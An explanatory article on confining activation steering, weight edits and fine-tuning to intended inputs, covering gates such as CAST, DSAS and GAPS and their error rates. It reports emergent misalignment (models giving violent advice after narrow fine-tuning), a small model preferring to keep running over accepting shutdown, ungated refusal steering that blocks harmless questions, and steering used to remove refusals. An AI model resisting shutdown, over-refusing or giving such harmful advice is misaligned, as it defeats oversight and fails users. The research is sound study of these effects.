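# Techniques for confining internal interventions to intended inputs

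## What does it mean to confine an intervention to intended inputs?

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Most people who want to change a model's behaviour change the prompt. Another way is to change the model internally, either by adding to the numbers it computes while it runs or by rewriting some of its stored numbers. Researchers have used such interventions to make models refuse dangerous requests, to replace one fact with another and to teach new tasks.

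An intervention is usually meant for certain inputs, such as requests for help with a crime or questions about one building in Seattle. These are the intended inputs, and the change wanted on them is the intended effect. Off-target change is everything else the intervention does, whether on other inputs or in behaviours that nobody meant to change. Confining an intervention means reducing off-target change while keeping the intended effect. This is difficult because most ways of reducing off-target change also weaken the intended effect.

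### Activations, weights and how to change them

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, passes every token through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. At each layer the token has an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers that encodes what the model has computed so far about that token and the text before it. Activations exist only while the model runs and differ between inputs. The weights are the matrices that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's, and they stay the same for every input.

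Activation steering alters the activations. In its simplest form it replaces an activation h with

h' = h + αv

where v is a steering vector and α sets its strength. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, describe the usual recipe. One runs the model on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that lack it, extracts the direction that separates the two sets of activations, and adds that direction at a chosen layer while the model writes its answer. For a refusal vector they took 100 ordinary instructions and attached typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a willing answer ("Sure! Let me"). The strength needs tuning by hand. Too small an α does nothing, and too large an α makes the text incoherent.

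A weight edit alters a matrix instead:

W' = W + Δ

The second matrix in each layer's feed-forward block, W, can be thought of as a lookup table. The vector that enters it is the key, k, and the vector that comes out, Wk, is the value. Meng, Bau and colleagues used this picture in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to rewrite single facts. They recorded the key that arrives when the model reads the last token of "Space Needle", computed a value that would make the model answer "Paris" rather than "Seattle", and solved for a Δ such that W + Δ maps that key to the new value. Their method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) because its Δ is a single column multiplied by a single row.

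Fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, also produces a Δ, only by many small steps rather than by one calculation. A popular economy is the low-rank update that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product is the change:

Δ = BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers. The update then depends on at most 8 directions of the incoming vector and changes the outgoing vector along at most 8 directions.

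### Why spill is the default

None of these formulas contains a term for the intended inputs. The steering vector αv is constant, so it is added whether a question is about explosives or the euro. A weight edit changes the output for a key k from Wk to Wk + Δk, so the output stays the same only where Δk is zero. In the rank-one case, Δ is a column b times a row a, so Δk is b multiplied by the dot product of a and k. The edit therefore shifts the output along b for every key that is not exactly perpendicular to a. Keys have thousands of entries and are almost never exactly perpendicular to a by accident.

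Most of these pushes are too small to change any word of the output. Those that do tend to fall on inputs whose keys resemble the edited key. Meng and colleagues used several editing methods to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in a model, then asked it about Robert Millikan, another physicist. After edits by two methods that use a trained network to predict the weight change, the model also gave Millikan's field as medicine.

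Steering can affect unintended inputs much more strongly. Lee and colleagues added their refusal vector unconditionally to seven chat models and tested them on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The models refused between 0 and 5.2% of the harmless prompts before steering, and between 46 and 98.6% with it. One small model no longer answered a request to name two countries that use the euro. The trade-off was worst for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5, where steering raised refusals of harmful prompts only from 80.7% to 84.4%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 3.0% to 80.6%.

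Interventions spill into other behaviours as commonly as they spill onto other inputs. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim et al., 2026) steered three open-weight models toward one behaviour at a time and scored the output on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50% of the behaviour pairs tested showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. The similarity between two steering vectors was a poor predictor of these side effects, explaining at most 23% of the variation in how one behaviour affected another. The effects could also be asymmetric. Steering one model toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Restricting the inputs does not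 prevent this kind of spill, since it also occurs on the inputs where the intervention is supposed to act.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice to use violence to make quick money. If coding requests count as the intended inputs, the change in how the model answers these other questions is off-target.

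Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 such datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test prompts from the domain of the fine-tuning data. They scored each increase in bad behaviour as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average score across behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored near zero, so the harmful answers caused the shift, not fine-tuning itself. Qwen3.8's score may be so low because the LoRA update reached the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. Part of Ministral's score may reflect ordinary damage, since the model lost almost 7 percentage points on capability tests. They also trained each model only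 once on each dataset.

The size of the effect depends a lot on the data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a control from the original discovery in which presenting the same vulnerable code as material for a security course removed most of the broad misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied which prompts the misalignment spreads to. They took 822 prompts from real chat users and measured, in the model before fine-tuning, how far each prompt's activation lay from the average of the fine-tuning data. Answers to more distant prompts tended to be less malicious after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. For three of the four datasets, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which may account for some of this. But the pattern also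 held for insecure code, where open-endedness cannot explain it.

In the same study, just converting the training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the phenomenon brittle and reports that the seemingly instant cure from a few good examples was largely an effect of response length. A low misalignment rate after a protective measure is therefore weak evidence that the measure worked, unless the same data, model and test produced a high rate without it.

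### How to measure a change

Some off-target change shows up only as a shift in probabilities. The standard measure for this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

with the sum running over all possible next tokens x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

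Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before an intervention and 0.6 and 0.4 after it. The KL divergence from the base model to the changed model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.365 − 0.139, which is about 0.23 nats. In the opposite direction it is about 0.31 nats, so a KL figure is incomplete without its direction. The first token is still the more likely one, so a test that compares only the most likely tokens would record no change, even though the model now samples the second token four times as often.

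Work on fact editing mostly evaluates answers, using three measures. Efficacy is success on the edited prompt, generalization is success on paraphrases of that prompt, and specificity is the lack of change on nearby prompts that the edit should leave alone. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) uses "reliability" for efficacy and "locality" for specificity, and both sets of terms are still used. Meng and colleagues built a test set, CounterFact, around these measures. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false fact to insert, such as a new location for a landmark, and includes two paraphrases and ten prompts about other subjects for which the original answer is true and should not change. An edit succeeds on efficacy and generalization when the new answer becomes more probable than the original, and on specificity when the original answer stays more probable than the new one.

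Measured specificity depends heavily on which prompts the tester chooses. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer it changes, and separates easy out-of-scope inputs, drawn at random, from hard ones, which resemble in-scope inputs. Tests on random inputs can miss nearly all of an edit's unintended effects. On zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark that pairs each edit with an unrelated fact, Meng and colleagues found specificity between 23.2% and 24.9% for all seven editors they tried on GPT-2 XL, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model. On CounterFact, which tests neighbouring subjects, plain fine-tuning of the same model lowered specificity from 78.1% to 40.4%.

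Another weakness of the zsRE figure is that it counts answers that match the true one, a common practice that *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) questions. A model that starts at 24% already gets most of the questions wrong, and an edit that swaps one wrong answer for another does not change the score. The formal definition in *MetaKE* (2026) avoids this by comparing the model's top answers before and after the edit, but it still does not detect a shift like the one from 0.9 to 0.6.

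### The two prices

Any method of confinement can reduce off-target change by weakening the intervention, and an intervention that does nothing causes no off-target change at all. A low level of off-target change is therefore not enough to show that a method works well. Evaluating a method requires measuring both the off-target change that remains and the intended effect that is lost.

Meng and colleagues' results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, show how misleading it can be to give only half the account. The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning of one layer with ROME and with a constrained version of the fine-tuning that caps how far any single weight can move.

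| Method, on CounterFact | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| The same with capped weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The cap restores specificity almost completely without reducing efficacy, but success on paraphrases falls by half because the model has learned to repeat the new fact in only one wording. ROME avoids this, so the tradeoff between specificity and generalization to paraphrases is not fixed, and a better-targeted change can do well on both. However, fifteen volunteers who compared texts from the edited models found ROME's somewhat less fluent than those from capped fine-tuning, a difference that the automatic scores had missed.

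Steering seems to involve a similar tradeoff. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) plotted how strongly a target concept appeared in the output of two Gemma 2 models against an average of eleven kinds of side effect. For methods with adjustable strength, more of the concept generally meant more side effects, although some weak settings improved off-target scores relative to the unsteered model. No steering method did consistently better than asking for the concept in the prompt.

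*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a set of tests for fine-tuning. A defence should prevent broad misalignment, leave the model coherent, and let it learn both harmless new tasks and the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. The last requirement is included because a defence that also blocks the narrow behaviour may just be stopping the model from learning anything unfamiliar.

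Four techniques try to lower the first price without paying too much of the second, and they differ in what they restrict.

- A gate restricts when the change applies. It reads the input or its activations and switches steering on only in the contexts it detects, as in CAST (conditional activation steering), the method Lee and colleagues built around their refusal vector.
- A null-space projection restricts which directions the change may use. It strips from Δ every component that would act on the keys of a reference set, a sample of inputs on which behaviour should stay as it was; Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, do this for fact editing.
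- A KL penalty restricts how far outputs may move, by adding to the training objective a cost for divergence from the original model.
- A low-rank or single-layer update restricts how much capacity the change has.

These techniques offer different guarantees. While a gate is shut, the model is exactly the original, so confinement depends on whether the gate opens for the right inputs. A projection can hold Δk at zero for the reference keys, but it gives no exact guarantee for keys outside their span. The penalty discourages change only on the text where training computes it. A low rank limits how many directions an update can affect, but it doesn't favour directions that other inputs don't use.

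Methods often combine these restrictions. ROME makes a rank-one change to one matrix in one layer, chooses the change that least alters the matrix's outputs for keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and includes a KL term when it computes the new value. Its scores on GPT-J reflect the combination, so measuring each restriction's contribution requires experiments that remove them one at a time.

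## How does conditional steering decide when to fire?

A gate multiplies the steering vector αv by an input-dependent number, usually between 0 and 1, so steering can be strong on one prompt and absent on another. Gates differ in how they compute this number, how often they compute it, and whether they use a single number for the whole activation. Most later designs extend CAST (Lee et al., September 2024) or use it as a baseline.

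CAST uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, here one for refusal. CAST uses the condition vector c only to recognise a kind of prompt, and never adds it to an activation.

### Finding a direction for harmful prompts

To compute c, Lee and colleagues started with two contrasting sets of prompts. For the harmful set, they had a language model write 90 prompts for each of the 45 categories in Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. They paired each of these 4,050 prompts with a random instruction from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks such as naming the continent Tunisia is in.

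They then ran every prompt through the model and, at each layer, averaged its activations over all tokens. For the refusal vector, they had averaged only over the tokens of the added reply ("Sorry I can't"), because the two sets used for that vector had the same questions but different replies.

They then mean-centred the averaged activations by subtracting the midpoint between the harmful and harmless means from each one, which removes whatever the two sets have in common. Principal component analysis on each layer's centred activations then finds the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, and this is the layer's c.

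Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so the direction it finds separates harmful from harmless prompts only if that difference is the largest one in the data. Any other difference between the two sets, such as length or phrasing, can also affect c.

### The comparison and its threshold

When a new prompt arrives, CAST projects its activation h onto c,

proj(h) = ((c·h) / (c·c)) c

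and takes the cosine similarity s between h and this projection. The steering rule is then

h' = h + f(s) αv

where f(s) is 1 if s exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise.

If activations had only two entries, with h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection of h onto c would be (3, 0), and the cosine similarity s between h and its projection would be 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. For h = (−3, 4), the projection is (−3, 0) and s is again 0.6. Since the projection always lies along c, s is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. It measures how much of the activation lies along the condition direction, whether pointing the same way as c or the opposite way, and harmful prompts need not score higher than harmless ones. In practice, the code also applies a tanh function to the projection, which compresses large entries.

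Lee and colleagues therefore use a grid search to choose the direction of the comparison, the layer and the threshold. They test many combinations and keep the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful prompts on which the gate fires). The best gate opens when s is above the threshold in four of the seven models they tested, and when s is below it in the other three. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the gate opens when s at layer 7 is less than 0.048.

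Thresholds don't transfer between models. Most harmfulness thresholds lie between 0.03 and 0.14, but Zephyr's is 0.558. A threshold like 0.048 leaves little room for error, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of around 0.016. Lee and colleagues call the method highly sensitive to these settings.

CAST makes the comparison once, on the model's first pass through the prompt. The condition layer comes before the layers that receive the steering vector (layer 7, versus layers 15 and 17 to 24, in Hermes), so the result is ready before steering begins. If the condition is met, CAST adds the refusal vector on that pass and every later one, for every token of the answer. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reimplements CAST the same way. Checking once takes almost no compute, but CAST doesn't revise the decision during the answer. It therefore won't steer if a harmless-looking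 prompt leads to harmful text halfway through, and a false positive steers the whole reply.

### What CAST gained and lost

Lee and colleagues tested gated and ungated steering on the same prompts, 500 harmless ones from Alpaca and 450 harmful ones from Sorry-Bench. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused without steering, with the refusal vector always on, and with the gate.

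| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: ungated | Harmful: gated | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: ungated | Harmless: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3, 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo, 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr, 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro, 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
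| NeuralDaredevil, 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5, 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

The gate removed at least 93% of the extra refusals of harmless prompts in every model, and more than 97% in all but Zephyr. In every model except the larger Qwen, it kept 76 to 83% of the extra refusals of harmful prompts. If the models responded to the prompts the gate missed as they would have without steering, the gate missed roughly one harmful prompt in five. The larger Qwen refused slightly more harmful prompts with the gate than with constant steering, perhaps because constant steering disrupted some refusals the model would have given anyway.

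For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta trained to refuse, rejected 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. The small Qwen model with gated steering comes close to these rates without any change to its weights.

These figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy. The harmful and harmless test prompts come from different collections, so a gate could partly succeed by recognising each collection's style. The harmful training prompts were variations on Sorry-Bench prompts, written with instructions to keep the sentence format similar. Since 4,050 is nine times 450, they were probably variations on the test prompts. Other groups later found CAST much less reliable on different data.

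The method for scoring refusals is also rough. An answer counted as a refusal if a trained classifier labelled it one or if it contained any listed word or phrase, such as "sorry", "illegal", "violence" or "harmful". An answer that explained how to commit a crime and added that it was illegal would therefore count as a refusal. This affects the steered and unsteered models alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute refusal rates.

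### Combining and inverting conditions

A separate condition vector for each topic lets users write rules. To refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions, the gate opens if either comparison succeeds:

f = 1 if s(hate) > θ(hate) or s(legal) > θ(legal)

Each condition has its own layer, threshold and direction. In Hermes, the condition for legal opinions is checked at layer 4 and the one for hate speech at layer 7. When conditions are joined with OR, steering fires if any of them is met, so adding a condition can add false alarms but can't remove them.

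Lee and colleagues built five such conditions, for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. They took 1,300 Alpaca instructions and had GPT-4o rewrite each one for every topic while keeping the sentence structure. For the legal set, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law". Because the topics share their phrasing, this tests detection better than comparing harmful and harmless prompts from two separate collections. The gates selectively made the model refuse prompts on the chosen topics. Reversing the sign of v made them remove existing refusals on a chosen topic instead. Combining rules that added refusals for one topic with rules that removed them for another worked less well, because the conditions sometimes conflicted.

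Flipping the comparison between > and < makes the gate open on exactly the inputs that used to leave it shut. A rule to refuse health questions then becomes a rule to refuse everything except health questions, which is useful for a medical assistant. The designer doesn't need examples of everything to be refused. Lee and colleagues tested inverted gates on four topics absent from the training data (gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware) and found that the gates still mostly induced refusal.

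With the gate inverted, the model refuses a health question that the detector fails to recognise and answers an unrelated question that the detector mistakes for one about health. The inverted gate blocked other topics more effectively when it restricted a model to hate speech than when it restricted one to legal opinions. Hate speech was further in meaning from the other topics, as measured with a separate language model, and across topics greater distance was associated with better results. In most cases, the inverted gate also worked better than instructing the model to answer on only one topic.

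### Scaling the strength token by token

CAST's single yes-or-no decision is crude for a long answer in which only a few words need changing. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace it with a strength between 0 and 1, which they compute afresh for every token and at every steered layer. Their method, DSAS, first appeared in December 2025 and works on top of any steering method. If T(h) is the activation after full steering, then DSAS sets

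h' = (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h)

For a plain steering vector, T(h) is h + αv, and the rule reduces to h' = h + g(h) αv.

The gate g is a probe, meaning a small classifier trained on activations. It is a logistic regression,

g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

with its own weights w and b at each layer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained it on just 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones. With so few examples and more than a thousand dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any two sets by accident, so they first reduced the activations to their five main components. The probe learned from sentence averages, since nobody had marked which tokens made a sentence toxic, but at run time it acts on single tokens.

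The harmless sentences are a reference set, separate from the examples of the desired behaviour. This separation matters when the desired behaviour is narrow. In one demonstration, the undesired topic was bananas, the desired behaviour was refusal, and the reference set consisted of similar sentences about other things ("The scientific name for the domestic cat is Felis catus"). When the model was given the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, ungated steering made it continue with programming code. With DSAS, it continued with text about an old man with many children, even at twice the steering strength.

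In their main test, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tried to reduce toxic language in three models with three kinds of steering. CAA adds a fixed vector, ITI pushes activations away from the toxic side of a classifier's boundary, and LinEAS applies a learned transformation. They used a classifier to measure toxicity in the models' completions of provocative prompts. They measured lost capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and with perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, where a higher score means the model predicts the text less well.

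Stronger steering also does more damage, so they varied the strength of each method and took the lowest toxicity it reached without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%, relative to the unsteered model.

| Toxic completions (%), without → with DSAS | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Gemma 2, 2B | Qwen 2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 14.2 → 9.8 |
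| ITI | 16.5 → 11.8 | 7.0 → 3.2 | 18.8 → 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 → 4.0 | 6.5 → 2.3 | 15.6 → 12.8 |

The gate reduced the remaining toxicity in all nine cases, by 18 to 65%. MMLU accuracy with and without it differed by at most 0.7 percentage points. The budget holds the damage roughly constant, so the gate's benefit appears here as a larger intended effect. Sparing harmless tokens leaves room for stronger steering on the toxic ones.

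The gate's benefit to capability is easier to see at fixed settings. With ITI at strength 1 and no gate, the small Qwen produced 12.1% toxic completions and its MMLU accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.2%. With the gate and strength 2, toxicity was 7.2% and accuracy was 59.1%. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues repeated this comparison at four positions inside the transformer layer for two models and all three steering methods. They judged the gate a clear improvement in 18 of the 24 combinations, and it never worsened toxicity, perplexity and MMLU accuracy all at once.

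The probe achieves this without being especially accurate. On 600 new comments, half of them toxic, it classified between 76 and 80% correctly, depending on the model. Within toxic comments, it ranked a token that human annotators had marked as toxic above an unmarked token from the same comments 70 to 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A soft gate can tolerate such errors because an uncertain reading produces moderate steering instead of full steering. When the researchers added heavy noise to the training activations, the probe's output settled near 0.5 everywhere, so the method became ordinary steering at half strength.

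Because the gate is soft, it never closes completely. If w·h + b is −3, g is still about 0.05, so the token receives 5% of the steering. DSAS therefore lacks CAST's guarantee that a closed gate leaves the model unchanged. DSAS also has to run at every token, and it slowed text generation by 2 to 6% compared with the same steering without a gate.

Whether steering strength is continuous is a separate choice from whether it is set for each token. *Dr. No* (2026) is a method for making image-reading models abstain from answering. It computes a continuous strength from the model's abstention-related features, but only once per input, as the model processes the prompt.

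A variant of DSAS that trains the gate and the steering transformation together shows why a gate needs a reference set. When the only objective was to make toxic activations resemble harmless ones, training produced a strength close to 1 for every token, because nothing in the objective rewarded keeping the gate closed. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues had to add a term that penalises any change to the reference activations. With a weight of 1 on that term, toxicity in the small Qwen was 12.4% and MMLU accuracy was 60.6%. With a weight of 50, accuracy matched the unsteered model's exactly, but toxicity rose back to 23.1%.

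### When earlier tokens matter

A per-token gate that uses only the current activation can't distinguish one odd word in a good passage from a passage that has gone wrong. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compares gates with and without memory under a fixed budget, which limits the share of tokens each gate may steer. When the budget and steering strength are equal, any difference in the outcome comes from which tokens are steered.

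Their memoryless gate steers a token when its activation has too little of the desired behaviour, measured along one direction. The gate with memory, CLABS, borrows from the feedback controllers of engineering. It defines an error e for each token, the gap between the desired alignment and the actual one, and keeps a running average ē of recent errors:

ē(t) = (1 − β) ē(t−1) + β e(t)

It then steers token t with probability

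p(t) = p₀ + κ₁ e(t) + κ₂ ē(t)

cut off at 0 and 1. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how strongly the gate responds to the present token and to the recent past, and p₀ keeps the average rate within budget. If β is 0.1, for instance, the average reaches back about ten tokens. A long drift away from the desired behaviour therefore draws more steering than a brief dip.

Eshraghi and colleagues found that, on two models and three target behaviours, both gates shifted behaviour more than other gates with the same budget and best preserved fluency. CLABS did best when the budget was small. Both gates steer only tokens that lack the desired behaviour, but ordinary text on an unrelated subject may lack it too. So they reduce the damage within an answer but don't by themselves keep the intervention off unintended inputs.

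### Steering only some dimensions

Even when a gate opens on the right token, it normally adds the whole of v. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add gates for the single entries of the activation, each of which they call a neuron. Their full update is

h' = h + α g(h) (m₁ ⊙ m₂(h)) ⊙ v

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, g is the gate from CAST or DSAS, and m₁ and m₂ are lists of zeros and ones. A neuron receives its part of the steering vector only where both lists have a one.

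The list m₁ is fixed in advance and marks the neurons that carry information about the behaviour at all. For each neuron, Fereidouni and colleagues computed the probability that its value is higher in a random undesired example than in a random desired one. A neuron with no information scores 0.5. With N₁ undesired and N₂ desired examples, chance alone makes the score vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

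σ₀ = √( (N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12 N₁N₂) )

They kept only the neurons whose scores were more than seven standard deviations from 0.5, which with 700 examples of each kind means below 0.39 or above 0.61.

The other list, m₂, changes at every generation step. It marks the neurons whose current value fits the undesired examples better than the desired ones. To find them, GAPS fits a bell curve to each neuron's values in each set of examples and checks which curve is higher at the current value. Suppose a neuron averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with the same spread in both. GAPS then steers it only when its value is above 1, because pushing an already harmless value further can only disturb the model.

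Fereidouni and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 (4B) and Qwen 3 (1.7B), steering at layer 15. To test toxicity, they sampled ten continuations for each of 500 toxic prompts. They also tried to keep seven concepts, such as clouds or footballs, out of the text, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each concept appeared. They used the same limits on lost capability as the DSAS study, except that they scored MMLU by the probability the model gave the correct option. In the table, the concept scores are percentages of the unsteered score, and lower is better throughout.

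| Gate | Toxicity (%), Gemma 3 | Toxicity (%), Qwen 3 | Concept score, Gemma 3 | Concept score, Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52 | 6.42 | 100 | 100 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 | 49.5 | 61.4 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 | 68.0 | 66.4 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 | 53.1 | 59.2 |

Fereidouni and colleagues plot ungated steering as a curve over many strengths and give no figure for it under this budget. In the toxicity curves, CAST and DSAS had lower perplexity than ungated steering at the same toxicity, and GAPS lowered it further or left it unchanged. But when Qwen 3 had to avoid concepts under strong steering, CAST preserved MMLU performance less well than ungated steering, and adding GAPS did not fully make up for the difference.

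The drop to 0.48% needs two qualifications. The budget limits damage but allows it to differ between methods, and DSAS with GAPS came closer to the limit, with a perplexity of 16.54 against 15.76 for DSAS alone. The researchers also chose the cutoff of seven standard deviations using this same model, task and gate. Neither accounts for the whole gain, since other cutoffs between five and nine gave toxicity between 0.40 and 0.70%. With m₂ alone, toxicity fell to 1.26% at a perplexity of 15.29, both lower than with plain DSAS, and the MMLU score was almost the same.

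Most of the improvement comes from m₂, which did better than m₁ in seven of the eight combinations of model, gate and task. Whether a neuron is currently carrying the undesired concept evidently matters more than whether it can.

### Checking the prompt's familiarity, or the result

All these gates rely on some direction or set of features that marks the undesired content. An unrelated input can score high on such a measure by accident. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, therefore add a gate based on how close a prompt lies to the examples used to fit the steering. They sum the closeness of the prompt's activation to the desired examples and to the undesired ones, with weights from the fitted model, and multiply the sums to get a support score p(x). Taking

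u(x) = −log p(x)

gives a number that grows as the prompt becomes less familiar. They compare it with the same number for a held-out sample of prompts of the intended kind, and weaken or switch off the steering if the new prompt ranks as unusually unfamiliar.

In their experiments, several ungated methods made models more truthful on one benchmark but clearly worse at MMLU and school mathematics. Their own method largely preserved those abilities and matched or beat earlier methods on most of the intended tasks across four models. Its likely weakness is that it could miss intended inputs in an unfamiliar form, since a harmful request in an unusual style could lie as far from the examples as a mathematics problem does.

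*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) adds a check on the outcome of steering. In each simulated scenario, the model chose between two answers, accepting a shutdown or keeping a process running. If a classifier flagged the scenario as shutdown-related and the model's unsteered answer was to keep the process running, the procedure tried five steering strengths, from weakest to strongest. It used the first one that switched the answer without moving much probability away from the two valid options. If none did, it returned the unsteered answer.

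The classifier correctly flagged 72 of 96 held-out shutdown scenarios and wrongly flagged 8 of 96 unrelated ones, but none of the answers to unrelated scenarios changed. Those scenarios had no shutdown answer to switch to, so an accepted change may have been impossible. The check was also very restrictive on the intended inputs. The model switched in only 2 of the 84 cases where the classifier had fired correctly and the model preferred to keep running.

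## What happens when the detector is wrong?

A gate can open on an unintended input, which then receives the full intervention (a false alarm), or stay shut on an intended input, so that the intervention has no effect (a miss). With a refusal gate, a false alarm makes the model refuse a harmless question, and a miss lets it answer a harmful request as it would have without steering.

### When intended inputs are rare

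Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful requests that the model should refuse. Its gate fires on 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the other 999,000 prompts. It fires correctly 900 times and wrongly 19,980 times, so about 96% of its firings are wrong.

The gate still does far better than constant steering, which would reach all 999,000 harmless prompts. But a balanced test would make it look almost flawless. On 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, the same gate would fire 450 times correctly and 10 times wrongly, and 98% of its firings would be on target. If π is the share of prompts that are intended, r the share of those the gate catches and f its false-alarm rate on the others, the share of firings that are on target is

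πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If π is one in 1,000 and r is 90%, f would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the firings to be correct. A test with 500 harmless prompts, like the one for CAST, can't measure a rate that low, because at that rate it would produce less than one false alarm on average.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. For a gate that opens below θ, lowering θ causes fewer false alarms but more misses. Lee and colleagues point out that users could adjust CAST this way, but they didn't explore it. They used the threshold with the best F1 score on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, which can be the wrong choice when harmful prompts are rare. The table compares two invented settings of one gate.

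| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 90% | 70% |
| False alarms on harmless prompts | 2% | 0.1% |
| F1 if half the prompts are harmful | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| F1 if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful | 0.08 | 0.52 |

A search on balanced data picks the loose threshold. In the service above, the strict threshold would cause 200 more misses but prevent 18,981 false alarms. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which F1 doesn't measure.

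GAPS, which gates single neurons, has the same assumption built in. Fereidouni and colleagues treat the desired and undesired concepts as equally likely when they decide whether a neuron's value looks undesired. For a neuron that averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, this puts the boundary at 1. If only one token in 1,000 were toxic, Bayes' rule would put the boundary at about 4.45. Fewer than 1% of toxic values would exceed that, so a single neuron like this is too weak a signal for rare events.

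### CAST on maths problems

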